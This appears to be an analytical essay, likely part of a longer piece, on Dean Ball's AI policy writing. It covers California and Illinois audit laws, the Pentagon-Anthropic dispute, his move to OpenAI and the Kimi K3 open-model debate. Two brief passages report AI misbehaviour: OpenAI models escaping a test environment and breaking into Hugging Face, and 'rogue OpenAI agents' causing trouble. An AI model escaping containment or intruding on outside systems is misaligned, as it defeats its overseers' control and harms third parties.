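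This is the most direct link between the newsletter's words and legislation, but it doesn't show that the essay inspired the bill. The two came out so close together that it is unclear which was first. Ball also told his readers that he had neither drafted nor reviewed any bill. He was then a fellow at Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, and said the essay reflected some of his work there. In *How Fathom’s Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, Fathom's Andrew Freedman traces the idea to the organisation's study of how America had governed earlier technologies.

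Ball credited an earlier paper on "regulatory markets" by Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and Hadfield praised SB 813 in the same press release. The newsletter probably helped explain and publicise an idea that several people were already developing.

The original bill gave companies more protection than Ball's essay had proposed. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains, a certificate would have shielded developers and businesses using their products from claims over injury and property damage unless they had caused the harm intentionally. In the committee's example, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software and sends its cars out anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. Ball's exception for recklessness would probably have let the family sue, but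 his proposal would also have made people bear the cost of harm caused by a certified developer's ordinary carelessness.

Consumer lawyers and child-safety advocates opposed the bill because of the shield. Business groups opposed it for other reasons, including vague standards and the exclusion of industry from the private bodies. The staff also noted that Fathom hoped to become one of those bodies. In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the shield with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence.

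The bill did not pass that year. Freedman planned to bring back a refined version in 2026 and expected similar bills in other states, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). By July 2026 SB 813 was a very different bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a public commission that would write two sets of standards, one for complying with state law and a more demanding one for safety. Approved private auditors, called independent verification organisations, would check AI systems against the safety standards. The committee listed no liability shield among the bill's provisions.

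Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, together with AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that they would add to a patchwork of conflicting rules. Ball had joined OpenAI two months earlier, but the company's support does not show whether he played any part in it.

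California kept Ball's state-approved private inspectors but changed the feature he thought was most useful. He wanted rival bodies to experiment with their own standards. In the July version, a government commission sets the standards, though outside experts can submit proposals. That version also appears to drop the central part of his plan, legal protection in return for certification.

### From voluntary checks to compulsory audits

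Other lawmakers have made independent verification mandatory. A 2026 Illinois law requires the largest frontier developers to hire outside auditors every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had backed the bill, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory testing of powerful models by qualified third parties. Support from companies of that size gave legislators strong reasons to consider audits whether or not they read Hyperdimensional.

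Ball has moved in the same direction. He and Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, wrote in the New York Times that "Congress should mandate audits of A.I. developers’ safety claims and processes", a line quoted by the hostile newsletter Dossier in *The Federal AI Moat*. They wanted independent expert bodies to do the audits under government oversight. This keeps the structure of Ball's 2025 proposal, but developers could no longer opt out.

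He returned to the subject in June 2026 in *What Should Be Done*, an essay of 35 numbered thoughts that also discussed the drawbacks of delaying new models. Judging by the replies on Hyperdimensional, he wanted auditors to examine AI companies as institutions instead of approving models one at a time, and to check how each company governs its use of AI to build better AI. Several readers pressed him on a weakness he had acknowledged, which was that auditors would be checking companies against safety frameworks the companies had written themselves. Ball expected standards to converge with experience. One reader asked what would give auditors leverage in the meantime, and another, who had worked in government, thought the plan would fail without a new federal agency in charge.

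That same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a federal bill with a similar structure, the Great American AI Act. The draft would have a federal centre license independent verification organisations and require large frontier developers to hire one twice a year. Such a bill takes longer than a few weeks to write, so Ball's June essay is unlikely to have shaped it. His earlier work with Fathom is a more plausible influence, because Fathom was already promoting "independent verification organizations" in October 2025 and the draft uses the same name for its auditors.

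## How have libertarians and accelerationists responded, and what changed when Ball joined OpenAI?

Libertarians helped Ball find his first readers. Cowen, who leads the Mercatus Center, where Ball used to work, linked to Ball's essay on SB 1047 in February 2024. In April, he published an email from Ball on his blog, Marginal Revolution, under the title *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*. He linked to the newsletter but didn't comment on the argument.

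Ball writes in the email that the bill seems designed for "a small group of people" who see the spread of AI as an existential risk. He calls its talk of models escaping from data centres "the stuff of science fiction". He also asks whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had first had to guarantee, at the risk of jail, that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes. The comparison is misleading because the bill targeted models at least as capable as almost any then in existence, not two hobbyists' first product. Ball also repeats his claims about perjury and phishing, which are the weakest part of his case against Mowshowitz.

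Ball's email leaves out his support for reporting requirements on frontier models, so it introduced him to Cowen's readers as simply an opponent of AI regulation. Ball had objected to that label in February, but he wrote the email himself, so Cowen can hardly be blamed for the omission.

Brian Chau ran Alliance for the Future, a group that campaigned against SB 1047, and appeared with Ball on a 2024 podcast episode, *California Comes for AI w/ Brian Chau & Dean Ball*. After legislators amended the bill that August, Chau wrote in From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* that it had gone from nuking Silicon Valley three times to "only nuking it twice". He blamed "unscientific Doomer billionaires" and accused Wiener of holding back the changes to control the story. He referred readers to Ball's "excellent article" for the full list of changes. Elsewhere on From the New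 World, he described concern about existential risk from AI as an "extreme ideology".

Chau wanted a careful reading of the amendments. He didn't mention in his attack that Ball had done one but also liked the new requirement to publish safety plans and had told his own readers to subscribe to Mowshowitz.

Free-market writers were still working with Ball just before he entered government. On 3 April 2025 he published "How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation" with Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the R Street Institute, and the free-speech campaigner Greg Lukianoff (Thierer 2022, a list of his publications that he kept updating).

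### Disagreements over private governance and state laws

Ball's private governance proposal got a mild welcome on the right. The Washington Examiner's *AI governance at a crossroads* called it an "interesting exploration". A critique in The Dispatch, a conservative magazine, was much less favorable to private AI governance in general. If companies join a private body to escape liability, according to the critique, then liability has to stay unpleasant enough to make them join, and lawmakers have a reason not to fix it. The critique also objected that officials would lose touch with the technology if they left the details to outsiders.

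Ball's later support for compulsory audits mostly addresses the problem of incentives, since a company that must hire an auditor needs no other incentive to do so. The worry about expertise is harder to answer. Since 2024, Ball has wanted the government to build its own technical expertise, but a state that relies on private auditors has less reason to pay for it.

He has also become friendlier to some state laws, which might surprise readers who knew him from the article with Thierer and Lukianoff. In a June 2026 podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he spoke well of the transparency rules in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and liked that they were converging. His complaints were about messier laws, such as Illinois's ban on AI mental-health services.

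### "Clawed" and the Pentagon

Ball's biggest break with the administration came in March 2026, over its treatment of Anthropic. The company had let the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, use its AI system Claude for classified work on the condition that it not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or to control lethal weapons that operate without a human in the loop. The Trump administration accepted both restrictions when it expanded the deal in July 2025, then changed its mind. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, moved to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation the government had reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries, and said military contractors could not do business with it.

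In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, Ball conceded a lot to the Pentagon. He wrote that defence contracts often limit how the military can use a product, as when a manufacturer certifies a fighter jet only for certain conditions. But Anthropic's limits seemed to him more like policy than engineering, and he thought the military probably shouldn't agree to such terms. He thought the department should have cancelled the contract and written purchasing rules to stop its contractors from accepting similar terms from their own suppliers.

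Ball objected to the punishment. He wrote that Hegseth had announced an intention "to commit corporate murder", although he thought Hegseth almost surely lacked the legal power to do so. He asked readers to imagine the military demanding everyone's Google search data and threatening to designate Google a supply chain risk if it refused. He argued that a company that can neither set its terms nor walk away no longer has private property in any real sense. He also expected investors to charge AI companies more for capital once they saw what the government might do to one of them. The essay opens with his father's death, and Ball treats the dispute as a "death rattle" of the American republic.

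This argument should have appealed to libertarians, and Russ Roberts, the free-market economist who hosts the EconTalk podcast, gave Ball a long interview about it, which the Hoover Institution (2026) published. Journalists were often more interested in who had written the essay. The headline of Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’* continued, "Even Trump’s Former AI Advisor Thinks the Pentagon’s Fight Against Anthropic Is Bad", and the article contrasted Ball with Trump supporters who had applauded the Pentagon. In *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*, Ezra Klein of the New York Times introduced Ball as both the author of Hyperdimensional and a former White House adviser, and told listeners that Ball was "furious". An article from the Council on Foreign Relations took up Ball's point in "Clawed" that the government had not designated any Chinese AI firm a supply chain risk.

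The best opposing case came from Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who defends open-source AI. His Stratechery essay *Anthropic and Alignment*, which addresses the dispute itself and isn't a reply to Ball, argues from power rather than law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson argues, no government will tolerate a private company that claims the final say over its use. He concludes that Anthropic must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy it or remove Amodei. Thompson also quotes Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, who argued that elected leaders, not corporate executives, should regulate the military. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz republished a conversation about Thompson's essay on its own website, a16z.

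Ball accepted that the Pentagon could refuse Anthropic's terms, and Luckey's argument is a good reason for it to do so. But the argument doesn't explain why the Pentagon should also threaten the rest of the company's business. Thompson offers an explanation, but it depends on AI becoming a rival to military power, and he admits that today's models are nowhere near that. In a follow-up quoted in Birchtree's *When the words on the page don’t match what you’re trying to*, he conceded that the government's actions "fly in the face of" property rights, but argued that those rights depend on whoever enforces them. This may be a good prediction of how governments behave, but it doesn't answer Ball's complaint that they shouldn't behave this way.

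Ball had already replied to the democratic argument in "Clawed". He warned readers not to assume that democratic control means government control, and thought the gap between the two had grown. He later told Cognitive Revolution that if he had still been at the White House, he "would have totally resigned over that".

### The OpenAI job and its terms

On 18 June 2026 Ball announced on Hyperdimensional that he would lead Strategic Futures, a new OpenAI team reporting to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. He started on 6 July. He said the small team would work on catastrophic risk, self-improving AI, the labour market, and relations between AI labs and governments. It would also help write legislative proposals and shape OpenAI's internal governance. A separate group would continue to handle lobbying.

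OpenAI had approached him when he was already thinking about working inside a lab. He explained in the June interview that many of the most important decisions would come before a model's release, when a company uses it internally for research. Laws that apply only on release don't cover that period, and outsiders can't see much of it.

Ball wrote that he would not have taken the job without editorial independence. That independence covers the newsletter, his X account and a book that Penguin Press plans to publish in 2027, and he can disagree with the company in public. But he said he might not be able to discuss future products, confidential plans or lawsuits involving OpenAI. He also told readers that his tone might change, as it had when he entered and left the White House.

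These terms prevent a manager from softening an essay before publication, but they don't remove Ball's interest in his employer's success. Ball said he expected no stark disagreements because he and OpenAI's leaders shared many objectives.

The Foundation for American Innovation kept Ball as a non-resident senior fellow and called his move to OpenAI "closer to an expansion of our relationship than an exit". Kwon told Axios that he and Ball would not always agree, "which is a good thing". Nathan Labenz, who hosts Cognitive Revolution, was pleasantly surprised that Ball had kept his freedom to write, and said OpenAI had not asked to review his interview with Ball.

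### The Kimi K3 dispute

Eleven days after Ball started at OpenAI, he posted on X about Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had just unveiled. The model came close to the best American systems. Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" and said he was surprised that accelerationists were so excited about them.

He argued that if customers can get something nearly as good for much less, frontier labs have less to spend on the next model and investors have less reason to fund it. The frontier would then advance more slowly.

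He went further and predicted that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. He called this "a dystopian hellscape". Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* repeated the phrase along with his new job title. He also predicted that the Trump administration would eventually create regulatory risk around the use of Chinese models, which he called "their best strategy".

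David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, in which a company gets rules written to hurt its competitors. Ball replied on X that he had not meant to recommend "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI". According to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball*, Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael then called him the AI industry's "supreme village idiot".

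Apart from the insult, Ball and Michael disagreed about facts. Ball had said that the Pentagon and other agencies had sent regulated companies a message by blocking their own employees from using Chinese AI. Michael answered that the bans came from a "democratic process" and were "not some Deep State scheme". Both could be right, because a government can adopt a ban properly and still frighten private companies away from the same product.

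Ball probably meant his remark about regulatory risk as a forecast. He had described the same effect four months earlier in "Clawed", writing that companies with significant government business avoided the Chinese company DeepSeek because the regulatory risk was too high. He worried there that the government had extended the risk to American AI. Still, his phrase "their best strategy" is easy to read as a recommendation, especially from someone whose employer would benefit. it-daily's *Debate on Open-Weight Models* reported that Ball was calling for regulations against Chinese models, although the quotation it printed began with "I suspect that".

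Ball later said that the hostility had made this kind of writing on X unproductive. He was talking about X, not Hyperdimensional.

### What critics made of the economics

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models, accepted Ball's reasoning about investment. "He is right," Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, explaining that strong open models reduce the labs' profit margins and make it harder for them to raise money. But he thought this was good for society, because cheaper models spread faster through the economy and let businesses adapt them to their own needs, while slower progress at the frontier gives people more time to deal with new dangers. Whether open models are "decelerationist" therefore depends on whether one cares more about how good the best model is or about how many people can use a good one.

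Lambert thought the comparison with communism was inaccurate, and that using the word without explaining it had caused much of the anger. Ball had also claimed that he had never met an advocate of open-weight models who didn't eventually concede the point. That claim is hard to reconcile with the response from Lambert, whom Ball had cited approvingly on the economics of open source only a month earlier.

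Kristian Stout (2026) attacked the comparison at greater length in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, published on Truth on the Market, a free-market law and economics blog. He wrote that open-source software is a public good that private companies pay for. The operating system Linux, for example, became the basis for Android and much of cloud computing, and companies made their money from the products around it. Ball could not claim, he argued, both that the frontier was valuable and that open models would wipe out the investment needed to reach it. In his view, free alternatives are little threat to the labs if customers keep paying extra for the best models, and if customers stop, they have decided that the extra quality isn't worth the price.

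Stout is persuasive about communism, but his last argument is too simple because it leaves out Ball's earlier point that labs have only a few months to profit from a lead. Customers might value frontier models highly and still buy the cheaper model three months later. Investment would then shrink but not disappear, roughly as Lambert expected.

Stout also thought a ban on open models would protect a small group of American companies from competition. If Chinese firms were selling below cost to hurt American ones, the government could bring an ordinary trade case, though he doubted it would succeed, because a lab that gives its model away has no obvious way to raise prices later. Rather than a ban, he wanted labs to guard access to their own models. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which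 gave him a recent example of what labs should fix first. Stout identified Ball as the author of Hyperdimensional, but he was answering a post on X and did not dispute any of the newsletter's essays.

Others made fun of Ball. In BuzzMachine's *AI Communism*, the media critic Jeff Jarvis called his warning "more shrill" than the New York Post's coverage of socialism in New York. An occasional reader of the newsletter was gentler, writing in *Open-source communism* that Ball was applying ordinary economic intuitions to a field that has historically worked differently, and had not been taken over by "OpenAI's mind-control machine".

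### Does his employer taint the analysis?

The suspicion about Ball's motives was reasonable. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that companies with closed models stand to gain if officials scrutinise open ones. Ball had long defended open models and still called himself a "spiritual supporter of open source" in June, but he was warning of a hellscape a month later.

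But his views had not changed suddenly. In that same June interview he said that the economics and national security side of open models was "pretty rough". He had already accepted the job by then, so the interview doesn't prove that he reached this view independently. Lambert's agreement is better evidence, because he builds and promotes open models and had good reason to reject the argument about investment.

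OpenAI's position was also softer than Ball's. A spokesperson told Axios that the Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness", and OpenAI later signed the open letter on American open-weight models. If Ball was trying to help his employer, he did it clumsily, because he gave administration officials a reason to attack the company.

One defence of Ball is that constant suspicion drives these discussions into private. People inside AI labs know things that outsiders don't, and if every frank post causes trouble for the company, they will take their arguments straight to officials, where people like Stout or Lambert can't reply. I think this is a good reason to answer Ball's arguments on their merits, but not to ignore who pays him. Readers can check an argument about investment for themselves, but they should be more careful when he makes a claim that depends on inside knowledge,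 or is silent on a subject his job prevents him from discussing. The defence also assumes that public debate replaces private lobbying, but a company can do both. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was due to meet lawmakers and White House officials the week after the dispute.

### Criticism from the left

In August the Revolving Door Project, a left-leaning watchdog group, included Ball in a series about the AI industry's ties to the administration. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) lists his roles at conservative think tanks and names him as the main architect of two of Trump's executive orders, one to speed up permits for data centres and another to promote exports of American AI. It notes that he and OpenAI both support federal preemption and opposed SB 1047. It also reports that OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, plus $660,000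 on outside lobbying firms.

The facts about his career are useful, but they don't show that OpenAI's money changed his mind. All of that lobbying happened before he started there, and he had opposed SB 1047 and supported preemption by the end of 2024. A more plausible worry is that OpenAI hired him partly because he already held views it liked, and that the job gives those views more weight. The Revolving Door Project also omits evidence that complicates its account, including his support for SB 53 and his attack on the administration over Anthropic. Its profile uses Hyperdimensional mainly as a source for his job description.

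Since then Ball has continued to criticise the industry in public. In his Harvard lecture in October, he said AI companies had largely accepted a future in which machines take more and more control of governments and businesses, and urged the audience to reject it. He said people in the industry agree on this future because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) also mentioned the rogue OpenAI agents that had caused trouble in July.

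However, criticising an assumption that the whole industry shares does OpenAI little harm. Opposing the company on a particular bill would be better evidence of independence. In July, for example, OpenAI endorsed a version of a Massachusetts safety bill that lacked the twice-yearly independent testing Anthropic had supported. Ball has called for compulsory audits, so he would have had grounds to criticise that choice.
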